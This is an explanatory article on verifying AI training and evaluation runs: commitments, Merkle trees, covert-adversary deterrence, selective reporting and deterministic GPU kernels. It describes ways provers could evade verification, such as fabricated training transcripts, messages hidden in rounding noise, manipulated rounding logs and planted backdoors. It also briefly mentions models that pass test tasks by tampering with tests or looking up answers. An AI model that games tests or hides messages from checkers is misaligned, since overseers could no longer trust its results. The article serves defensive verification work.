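# Verifying that independently run AI evaluations or training runs agree, and deterring defection

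## What it means for two AI runs to agree, and who might cheat

Verifying an AI run means checking a reported result, such as a test score or a trained model, by repeating all or part of the computation behind it and comparing the outcomes. It draws on cryptography, numerical computing, statistics and the economics of deterrence. People who rent computing power and outside testers of AI models need it, and governments that want a treaty on AI would need it too.

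Suppose a client wants its language model to write better legal letters. It pays two companies to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a set of example letters, and gives both the same instructions. Each company sends back a file, and the files differ. Both companies may have done the work faithfully, one may have stopped early and billed for the whole job, or the instructions may have left out a setting that each company filled in its own way. The client cannot tell which happened from the files alone, and it cannot repeat the training to check because it lacks the machines, which is why it hired the companies.

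The files contain a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's output fits the examples. Inference means using the trained model to produce output, and an evaluation gives the model a set of test tasks and scores its answers. Training and inference both involve randomness, for instance in shuffling the examples or picking among likely next words. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so two runs with the same seed can draw the same "random" sequence.

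Each of the two companies is a prover, a party that runs a computation and reports its result. A verifier checks the report, usually by repeating part of the computation. If two provers contradict each other, a referee decides between them. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for settling such disputes over AI jobs, explains that the referee must be a party with little computing power because a client with a powerful, trusted referee would simply have given it the job. In practice the client may act as referee itself.

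### Three standards of agreement

Bitwise agreement means that two results are identical in every bit. To test for it, each company can send the client a hash of its file instead of the whole file, and the client can compare the hashes. A hash is a fingerprint, a few dozen characters long, that in practice changes whenever the file changes. If the hashes don't match, the client learns that the files differ but not where or by how much, because changing one bit among billions alters the hash as much as substituting an entirely different model.

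A bitwise match supports the strongest claim, that both results come from the same computation down to the last rounding. It can also provide evidence about the set-up. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests a machine handles together can all affect a model's exact output. But some software gives the same output however many requests the machine handles at once, so a match between outputs from that software reveals nothing about the number of requests.

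Other comparisons use a tolerance threshold, the largest difference between two runs that the verifier will attribute to noise rather than cheating. Engineers used such thresholds long before language models existed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs run on different microprocessors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay.

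A match within tolerance supports the claim that the reported result is close to what the declared computation would have given, but it does not rule out departures from that computation that change the result by less than the tolerance. Cankaya is concerned that a prover could hide messages in the small variations of a model's output, or alter its software to make room for unreported work, and blame the discrepancy on rounding. Lowering the tolerance leaves less room for this but causes the verifier to flag more honest runs as mismatches.

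The usual standard for evaluation scores is statistical agreement. Suppose two evaluators each draw 500 questions at random from a large pool and put them to a model that can answer 70% of the pool. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If one evaluator reports 72% and the other 68%, chance could easily explain the difference. Agreement in this sense means that the scores are consistent with the same underlying level of performance. It doesn't show that the evaluators ran the same computation, or even the same model, since two quite different models can both score 70%.

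The standard the client needs depends on what it fears. Its two files could produce equally good letters even if almost every bit differed, so a client who cares only about the letters may accept matching scores. But matching scores are weak evidence that neither file contains a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only on a particular trigger. Arun and colleagues list backdoors among what a malicious company might insert.

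### Why two runs disagree

Some disagreement between runs is numerical noise, because chips round their sums and the order of addition changes the rounding. But much of what is taken for noise comes from an unstated difference in set-up. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on its chips, the values inside the model differed by 1 to 5%. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical bits on the same type of chip. If the instructions specified the chip but not the CUDA version, two runs could match or differ even though both parties followed them.

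Defection means knowingly departing from the agreed run or misreporting its result. For example, a company might save effort by training for less time than it claims and returning an approximate result. Faults are unintentional. A machine may be misconfigured or a memory chip may fail, and the prover reports the damaged result in good faith.

A fault and a defection can produce the same wrong file. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) covers computers that belong to many different owners and jointly provide a service. It separates selfish machines, which deviate to gain something, from "Byzantine" ones, which may deviate for any reason, including malice, breakage or misconfiguration. Grouping these causes together does little harm when the goal is to keep a service running, because the service has to withstand wrong answers whatever their cause.

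Intent does matter for blame. A dispute procedure such as Verde can prove that a prover reported an incorrect output, but not that the prover meant to. One way around this is to base penalties on the result alone. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a client gives the same task to two cloud companies, each of which puts down a deposit that it loses if it delivers a wrong result. The client then doesn't need to prove intent, but an honest company with a faulty machine can also lose its money.

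### When agreement proves little

Suppose the two files had matched. The client would be relieved, and might be wrong to be.

The companies could have colluded. Dong and colleagues call this the biggest challenge of using only two providers, because the client may accept a wrong result if both return it. Hiring more providers makes collusion harder but costs more. Dong and colleagues estimated that companies could save 50 to 69% by moving their computing to a cloud, so paying three clouds for the same task would very likely cost more than keeping the work in-house. A dispute procedure doesn't help against collusion. In Verde, the referee acts only when the reported outputs differ, so it never checks a false result that the provers agree on.

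One company could also have copied the other's result. The standard remedy is for both companies to publish commitments before either reveals anything. A commitment is a value, often a hash, that binds a party to data it may reveal later. Hashing the result alone is not enough, because honest results would have the same hash, and a company that did no work could republish its rival's. Each company therefore hashes its result together with its own name and a secret random number, and discloses all three at the end. This prevents copying from the public record, but one company could still give its result to the other privately beforehand.

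A party can commit to a large set of items with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it prove that one item belongs to the set without revealing the rest. The party hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the party to the whole set. To prove that an item was in the set, the party reveals the item and one neighbouring hash at each level, or about 20 hashes for a million items. Arun and colleagues use Merkle trees so that a referee can examine a single operation from one training step without receiving the whole model.

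Matching results may also contain the same honest mistake. Knight and Leveson tested how far separate work protects against this. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases. Twenty-three versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and some inputs caused eight versions to fail.

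Language models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. These results come from different models answering exam questions, so the percentages do not apply to repeats of one training job. They are relevant to evaluations in which a panel of models grades the answers, since several graders may be little better than one.

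Repeated runs are more prone to shared errors than the students' programs, because parties who want a bitwise match have to follow the same detailed specification and usually run the same code. A bug in that code will appear in both results. A specification that fixes more details of the run makes honest results match more reliably, but it also makes a match weaker evidence that the specification was right.

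### Who might cheat

A verifier has to assume something about the parties. The most familiar assumption is that a majority are honest, which lets the client accept the answer most providers report. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) gives a procedure that guarantees the client will determine the correct answer as long as one server is honest, and Verde adapts this approach to AI. If every provider in Verde is dishonest and each reports something different, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining provider's false output.

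Cryptographers have traditionally sorted adversaries into two kinds: semi-honest ones, which follow the agreed procedure but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, which may do anything. A company with a reputation to lose fits neither kind. Skipping half the training would break the agreed procedure, but the company would probably not do it if it expected to be caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell introduced a type between the two, the covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects not to be caught. They had in mind businesses, politicians and diplomats for whom the embarrassment would be too damaging.

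Aumann and Lindell's definition gives a procedure a deterrence factor ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, and requires that anyone who attempts to cheat be detected with probability at least ε. This probability has to be measured over the runs in which a party cheats, since a party that cheats in 1% of its runs cannot be caught in half of all its runs. Their basic protocol achieves ε = 1/2, and a version that uses more resources reaches 9/10. They stress that undetected cheating still succeeds. Exposure also has to convince outsiders to hurt the cheater, and *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) describes a stronger variant in which honest parties can produce a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check.

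Economists' models instead assume that participants maximise profit. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, assume two rational provers, each maximising its payment minus the cost of computing, and design a mechanism under which both report honestly while the verifier spends no effort on checking. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrency security, connects the two approaches by likening covert adversaries to rational players with a punishment added to their utility function. It also criticises one such framework for leaving out irrational attackers, since defenders do not always know what an attacker wants. Models of rational players can also leave out collusion. Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational machines do not collude, count any that do as Byzantine, and allow at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine machines among n, which is two out of eight.

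| Assumption about the parties | What the verifier can then do | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Most are honest | Accept the majority's answer | The wrong answer wins the vote, with no sign of trouble |
| At least one is honest | Let a weak referee settle disputes | The referee accepts a false output, or no dispute ever arises |
| All are rational and follow their profit | Set payments and stakes so that honest work pays best | A party with other motives, or with a secret side payment, cheats anyway |
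| Any cheat is covert | Make checks that catch cheating with a known probability | The threat of exposure deters nobody, and whatever the checks miss succeeds |
| Some accept being caught | Rely only on proofs or checks that block every false result | Nothing in security; the verifier has paid for protection it did not need |

The bottom row is the safest assumption, but it is also the most computationally demanding. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof of correct computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Most practical schemes therefore assume something about what the parties want, and how plausible that assumption is depends on the setting.

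In rented computing, the client has a contract, a price and a choice of providers, so it is reasonable to guess that providers will be rational or covert. At least one of several providers is likely to be honest only if they are really separate, and Arun and colleagues warn that companies may collude or run their work in the same third-party data centre.

A developer reports how its own model scored, and an outside evaluator tries to reproduce that score, often without the weights and through access that the developer controls. The evaluator may then be unable to compare the two runs bit for bit. The developer has a reputation to protect, which fits the covert model, but it also has a commercial interest in the score.

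When rival states verify each other, each may be both prover and verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare a lack of verification to a prisoner's dilemma, in which states miss agreements that both would have wanted. They judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but could become so with about five years of serious effort. Much of the difficulty is that the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also expose military or commercial secrets. Cankaya treats a rival state as a covert adversary, which complies while detection is likely. This assumption may be too optimistic for a state that expects a decisive advantage from cheating and has no court to answer to.

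## Fixing and committing to the run before it starts

A verifier can call a result wrong only if the parties agreed beforehand what the right run was. The client with two different files never settled that, so each company can defend its file as a fair reading of the instructions. To prevent this, the parties write the run down in full before it starts, and commit to each piece of it before they know what it would pay to change. The order is as follows:

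1. The parties write a specification that settles every choice that could affect the result. If they leave a choice open, a party can settle it in its own favour and call the difference honest.
2. They publish a hash of the specification. Without it, a party can rewrite the specification to match whatever result it got.
3. Each prover carries out the run and keeps the records that the parties agreed on.
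4. Each prover publishes a commitment to its result and records. A prover that hasn't committed can copy another's result, or repair its records once it learns which parts the verifier will inspect.
5. The verifier draws random challenges, which select the parts of the run to check. If a prover knows them before it commits, it can do those parts properly and make up the rest.
6. The prover reveals the selected parts, and the verifier compares them with the commitment before repeating them. The parties need to agree that a refusal counts as a failure, or a cheat would simply decline to reveal anything.

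### The training specification

For a training run, the parties have to fix:

- the initial weights, or the seed and generator that produce them
- the training data, and the order in which the run uses them
- the training code, including the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce
- the settings of the optimizer, the rule that turns each measured error into a change in the weights
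- every other random seed
- the checkpoint interval, meaning how often the prover saves the weights and the optimizer's state

Parties who want a bitwise match also have to name the chips and software versions.

The initial weights and the data order are very useful to a cheat, although they look like the least important things to fix in advance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a prover that has trained a model on forbidden data and wants a false training record that uses only permitted data but ends in the same weights. If the prover can choose the initial weights, it can start the false record close to the finished model, or even at it, with no training steps. If it can choose the data order, it can arrange or invent examples so that each step moves the weights in the direction it wants.

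Choi and colleagues' remedy stops the prover from choosing the initial weights and the data order. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes those hashes together with a 32-bit number it chooses to get a seed. Public generators turn the seed into the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one item gives a completely different order, and the prover can't tailor the data to the initial weights because it doesn't know them until the data are fixed. The method fails for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become the training data and can't be hashed in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models. If the data arrive in large batches, Choi and colleagues suggest using a new seed for each batch.

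The checkpoint interval determines how finely a verifier can inspect the run. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so a verifier could repeat each of the 18 segments separately. A prover that picked its checkpoints after the run could leave out the stretch it wanted to hide.

### The evaluation specification

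An evaluation has more details to specify in advance than a training run, because the score depends on much besides the model. It depends, for example, on the harness, the software that presents test items to the model, gives it tools and scores its answers.

| What to fix | What can happen if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Model version, by exact identifier or a hash of the weights | Two evaluators test different models under one name |
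| Test items, or the rule for drawing them | A party drops the items that its model fails |
| Prompts, word for word | A party tries many wordings and keeps the best |
| Harness and its version | The same model gets very different scores |
| Tools, such as web search | One model looks up what another has to work out |
| Token budget, the amount of text the model may process or produce per item | A larger budget buys a higher score |
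| Number of attempts, including retries after errors | A party reports success in five tries as if it were one |
| Scoring rule, including any grading model and its prompt | The same answers earn different marks |
| Treatment of cheating by the model | Evaluators score the same behaviour in different ways |

Some of these choices affect scores more than most differences between models do. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of them in one harness and 34.9% in another. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on the first attempt, but 52.9% when a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

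The last row of the table needs a rule because a model may find the answers online or tamper with the tests instead of solving the task. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and passes another 10 by cheating. It scores 70% if the evaluator accepts the cheating, 60% if the evaluator marks those tasks as failures, and 67% if the evaluator excludes them. Two evaluators could therefore report different scores even if both read every answer correctly.

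Much of this list resembles a preregistration, a plan that researchers publish before collecting data so that they can't adjust it to fit the results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template in which researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The template is meant for studies of how models behave, which give researchers more freedom than a standard benchmark does. In one simulation, Vaccaro tested whether showing a model a number pulls its later estimates towards that number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion.

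Writing down the model version doesn't guarantee that the provider serves it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), software compared the identifier returned with every answer to the recorded one and stopped if they differed. This check catches an unannounced update but not a provider that swaps the model and returns the old name. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that states run evaluations in secure hardware that can confirm that the code and weights are those used in training or deployment. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

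A locked specification can also contain a mistake. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a scoring bug produced a false gap of 48 percentage points, and the researchers found the error only by reading the raw answers beside their scores. The parties therefore need a rule for changes. The physics researchers never edited a locked file. If they found a flaw, they issued a new version with its own hash and flagged the deviation in the results. The parties can also allow specific changes in advance. The preregistration in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) permitted one change of graphics card and driver before the first replication call, and required the run to stop at any later change.

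### Committing to scores before revealing them

When two evaluators test the same model, the second to report can copy the first score, or run the test and then adjust an awkward result to be closer to the first. The remedy is commit-then-reveal, as with the two fine-tuning companies. Each evaluator publishes a hash of its score, name and secret random number before either reveals its score or number.

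The secret number is essential because scores are easy to guess. A percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, so without the secret number the second evaluator could hash them all and find the match. The parties also need a deadline for revealing. Otherwise an evaluator that dislikes how its score compares with the first could claim to have lost its secret number.

Pardasani and Singh use the same two phases for a different purpose in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026). Their judges are language models that grade other models' answers, and each judge must commit to its score before it learns which model wrote the answer. Their evidence that judges need this is thin. They compared anonymous with named grading for 18 pairings of judge and candidate on two broad categories of question. Three of the 36 comparisons reached the usual 5% significance level, and chance alone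 would produce about two. They report larger effects in narrower groups of questions, but searching through subgroups tends to produce large effects by chance. Having judges commit first is still worthwhile because it takes little extra work.

### Why the challenges must be unpredictable

A verifier may be able to repeat only ten of a training run's 1,000 segments. If the prover learns which ten before it commits to the run, it can carry those out faithfully and fabricate the other 990 without being caught. If it commits first, any segment it fabricates could be one the verifier repeats.

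A prover that can predict when a check will happen can also prepare for it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips occasionally record the weights held in their memory so that an inspector can later work out what the chips were training. The recordings have to come at random times, because a prover that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. Shavit adds that verifiers can keep their methods of analysis secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a prover has to commit to its account without knowing how it will be tested.

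A prover may worry that the verifier will choose challenges to harm it, or will leak them to a rival. The two can instead draw the challenges jointly. Each commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines which segments are challenged. Neither can steer the outcome as long as both are bound to reveal.

In an evaluation, the test questions can serve as the challenge, but the developer must then commit to its model before seeing them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes such an exam, in which the organisers publish the questions and the harness after scoring so that others can repeat the test. *TRUST* (2026) adds an earlier commitment, in which the test's sponsor publishes a hash of the questions before developers register their models. This stops the sponsor from choosing questions to favour or disadvantage a particular model.

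The challenge can even be a model that doesn't exist yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers registered their protocol in March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. They used the first qualifying model released as their main test, so they could not have tuned the protocol to it.

### Reporting the best of ten runs

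A party can mislead without falsifying anything by running an evaluation several times and reporting only the best score. If a model's true average is 70% and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 71.5%, because the expected maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of two runs will average about 70.6%, and the best of 100 about 72.5%.

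Noise of this size is realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 software problems, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. One set-up averaged 23.9% but reached 26.4% in its best run, 2.5 points higher by chance alone. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words.

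Committing to the number of runs in advance removes the gain. An evaluator that commits to one run and reports it has an expected gain of zero. If it commits to ten runs and reports their average, the expected gain is still zero, and the standard error falls from 1 point to about 0.3. It could even commit to reporting the best of ten, because readers would then know to subtract about 1.5 points.

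This works only if the evaluator can't start again unnoticed. It might register ten separate single-run evaluations and reveal only the one that went well, so someone has to count every registration, including the abandoned ones. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, build this into a protocol for auditing AI research agents. An independent authority records each audit before it starts, and every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. Without such an allowance, a false claim with a 5% chance of passing one audit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. This part of the protocol is untested, because no independent authority oversaw the audits that Ning and colleagues report.

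A harder case arises when an evaluator rehearses in private before it registers anything. Rehearsal doesn't help if each run has new random noise. But if the specification fixes the seed and the software repeats exactly, the evaluator can try ten seeds and commit to the one that gives the best result. Drawing the seed after the commitment, like any other challenge, prevents this. The seed rule of Choi and colleagues protects against false records but not against this kind of selection, because they let the prover choose its 32-bit number so that it can experiment with different seeds.

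Selective reporting has already affected Chatbot Arena, a prominent leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best, and counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Choosing among versions differs from choosing among repeats of one run, because the best-scoring version may really be better, with only part of its lead due to luck. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) makes a milder request, that evaluators disclose any earlier runs they did not report.

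### The training transcript

For training, the record that the prover commits to is the training transcript. Shavit defines it as three things:

- the metadata needed to repeat the run, including its settings, random seed and loss function
- the training data in the order in which the run used them, batch by batch
- a series of checkpoints, with the optimizer's state where the optimizer keeps one

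Shavit's scheme builds on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier scheme for showing that a party did the work of training a model. It aims to let governments check that nobody has used a large stock of AI chips to break agreed rules on training. Each time a chip records its weights, it stores a hash of them. The prover must then supply a training transcript that leads to those weights. It first supplies only hashes of the transcript, to avoid revealing its data or model, and later supplies the full contents on a group of machines that both sides trust. Those machines confirm that the contents match the hashes, repeat selected segments of the training and report only whether the prover passed.

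Shavit also suggests that the prover commit to the settings and data before training starts, with the chip storing their hash. At that point the prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will record them, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to the recorded weights. As with the seed rule, it is unclear how to extend this to reinforcement learning. The transcript also requires a lot of storage, because each checkpoint may take up terabytes.

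### A fixed record can still be false

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the prover committed to it, but not that the record was true, because a prover can hash an invented transcript as easily as an honest one. Shavit's simplest example is a prover that trains a model for months and then claims that the recorded weights were only the random starting point. A prover could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, to stay under a limit on the size of runs. If every run must start from weights produced by a known generator and a short seed, the verifier can catch both lies by regenerating those weights and comparing them with the record. Other false transcripts are harder to rule out, and Shavit leaves a provably secure test for them as an open problem.

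Commercial tools have the same limit. Ortega, Decker and Boneville's *Introducing REE* describes software from their company, Gensyn, that issues a receipt tying a model, prompt and settings to an output. It distinguishes between validating a receipt, which shows only that nobody has tampered with it, and verifying it, which means running the job again. To learn whether a committed record is true, a verifier has to repeat some of the work or obtain evidence that the prover did not write, such as a chip's own log or data from a tap on the data centre's network.

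## Making honest repeats match bit for bit

Two companies can follow a complete specification to the letter and still send back different files, because computers round their sums and the rounding depends on the order of addition. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to −100,000,000 has to round the answer back to −100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore add up to 1 or to 0:

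- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

Rounding errors inside a language model are usually much smaller relative to the result, but they can still change what the model writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it scores every possible token. In greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. If the top two scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

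In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often the chosen token changes when a server handles a request together with others. Across five models, it changed at 0.3 to 1.3% of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%. At that rate, if steps were independent, a 200-token answer would have a 62% chance of at least one change. In training, a rounding difference changes the weights that the next step starts from, so two correct runs can drift steadily apart.

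### What changes the order of addition

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work in parallel. To add a long list of numbers quickly, a GPU can split the list among its cores and then combine their subtotals. The program that carries out one such operation is called a kernel. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation, and each may split the list differently.

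The software often chooses a kernel based on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small one, many cores would otherwise sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows how large the effect can be. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

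Thinking Machines Lab found that repeated runs differ mainly because the load on the server varies. A common explanation had been that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time, which showed that the order was not the main cause.

This affects evaluations too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Two honest evaluators could disagree on 2.5% of answers because one tested at a busier time, although their total scores might differ by less.

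The type of GPU affects the results because its circuits add small groups of numbers in a pattern that software can't alter. Different GPUs also approximate functions such as exponentials and square roots in slightly different ways. When Cankaya ran the same model and prompt on several GPUs, the results from two versions of NVIDIA's A100 matched exactly, as did those from two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, but the results from the A100, A40, L40S and H100 all differed from one another.

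Atomic addition is harder to deal with. Each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and two runs on one machine can differ even with identical settings. Atomic additions are rare in inference. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels for models whose weights had been compressed to integers. One such model, Qwen3-8B, gave repeatable results with one kernel but not with another.

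Except when atomic additions are used, the set-up determines the rounding, so a verifier can get a match either by making the order of addition the same everywhere or by learning enough about the prover's run to reproduce its rounding.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the load. Thinking Machines Lab did this for matrix multiplication by using one kernel configuration for every batch size. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, was harder because a long text has to be split among cores to keep them busy. Standard software chooses the number of pieces according to the load, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels,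 all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

It is less clear how much batch-invariant kernels slow a system down. Thinking Machines Lab reported a performance loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone. In its test of a whole system, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version took 62% longer than the standard kernels, although the company had put little effort into making it fast.

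*LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger loss, with a batch-invariant matrix multiplication running 63% slower than the standard one. It also describes a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims to have nearly eliminated this slowdown. Its April 2026 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One handles a whole text on a single core group, and the other spreads a text over several groups when the first would leave part of the chip idle. The report gives no figure for the overall slowdown, so outsiders can't compare it with other results.

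Xin and colleagues' measurements make the claim more plausible. The built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent, their own method, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and mismatches arise when the software switches between them, so Detent finds the few values that control the switching and holds them constant. The best values depend on the traffic, and runs using values tuned for one kind of work took up to 4.17 times as long on another.

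Chu and colleagues save time by using a repeatable kernel only where the model's top two tokens have close scores. In their tests, this restored identical answers while rechecking about 19% of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Qwen2.5-14B. For a reasoning model with more near-ties, it rechecked half of the steps. The method makes the output text match but not every internal value, so it suits two evaluators comparing answers better than a verifier comparing hashes of those values.

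None of these methods makes different types of GPU agree. An A100 and an H100 can both run batch-invariant kernels and still round differently.

### RepOps: one order on every GPU

Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library of reproducible operations, because Verde's dispute procedure works only if honest provers with different GPUs get identical results. The library's matrix multiplication is a simple loop:

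```
for each row i:               (any order, in parallel)
  for each column j:          (any order, in parallel)
    total = 0
    for k = 1 to K:           (always in this order)
      total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
    C[i,j] = total
```

The entries of C don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute many at once. Within each entry, it always adds the products in order from first to last. Two GPUs that follow the same standard for 32-bit arithmetic therefore round at the same steps.

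The extra time depends heavily on the model and GPU, as Arun and colleagues' comparisons with ordinary 32-bit PyTorch, the most common AI software library, show:

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
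| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Small models have high overhead on the A100 because the fixed order leaves too little parallel work to use the whole chip. Matrix multiplication shows the same pattern, with an overhead of about 200% for matrices 256 numbers wide and 35 to 70% for large ones.

This version of RepOps supports only 32-bit precision, because GPUs follow the common standard less consistently at 16 bits. Developers usually train language models at 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so those who switched to RepOps would lose more than the table suggests. RepOps also supports only runs that fit on a single GPU in this version.

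### Logging the rounding decisions

Another way to get matching results from different GPUs is to let each one add numbers in its own order and remove the resulting errors afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has both parties compute each layer of the model in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits. Any disagreement should affect only the last digits of the 64-bit number, which the rounding discards.

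Rounding can fail to make results match when a result lies close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. If both parties round to whole numbers, a prover that gets 2.5001 rounds to 3, while a verifier that gets 2.4999 rounds to 2. To prevent this, the prover logs which way it rounded, and the verifier rounds in the same direction. But copying the direction every time would also cause errors. If the prover gets 3.0001 and the verifier gets 2.9999, both round to 3 on their own, but a verifier that copied the prover's "down" would get 2. The prover therefore marks in the log which of its results lie near a switching point, and the verifier copies the direction only for those.

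Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training normally gave different weights on each of the three types of NVIDIA GPU they used. With the log, the weights matched exactly for every pair of GPUs. The prover took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

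The compressed log took 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, so an 18,000-step run of this small GPT-2 would need about 360 GB. Almost all of this is wasted, because the verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, but nobody has found a reliable way to predict which ones.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the errors stay within the extra digits. They add that the method requires a higher precision than the finished model needs, which rules out the savings from low-precision training, and that the logs take up a lot of space. They understate the storage problem by attributing an 18 MB log to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model tested had 117 million, and a larger model would need a larger log because the log grows with the size of the layers' outputs.

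A dishonest prover could also manipulate the log. If it knows which GPU the verifier uses, it can find the close calls and choose how to round each one. Twenty close calls allow about a million combinations, and the prover could keep whichever resulting model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues reply that all of these models come from the correct data and settings, and differ from each other less than models trained on the same data in different orders. A prover therefore probably couldn't plant a chosen backdoor this way, but Srivastava and colleagues leave open what else it might achieve.

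### Recording the set-up and emulating the GPU

Cankaya leaves the prover's software as it is and asks for a record from which the verifier can work out every rounding. The prover has to record five things:

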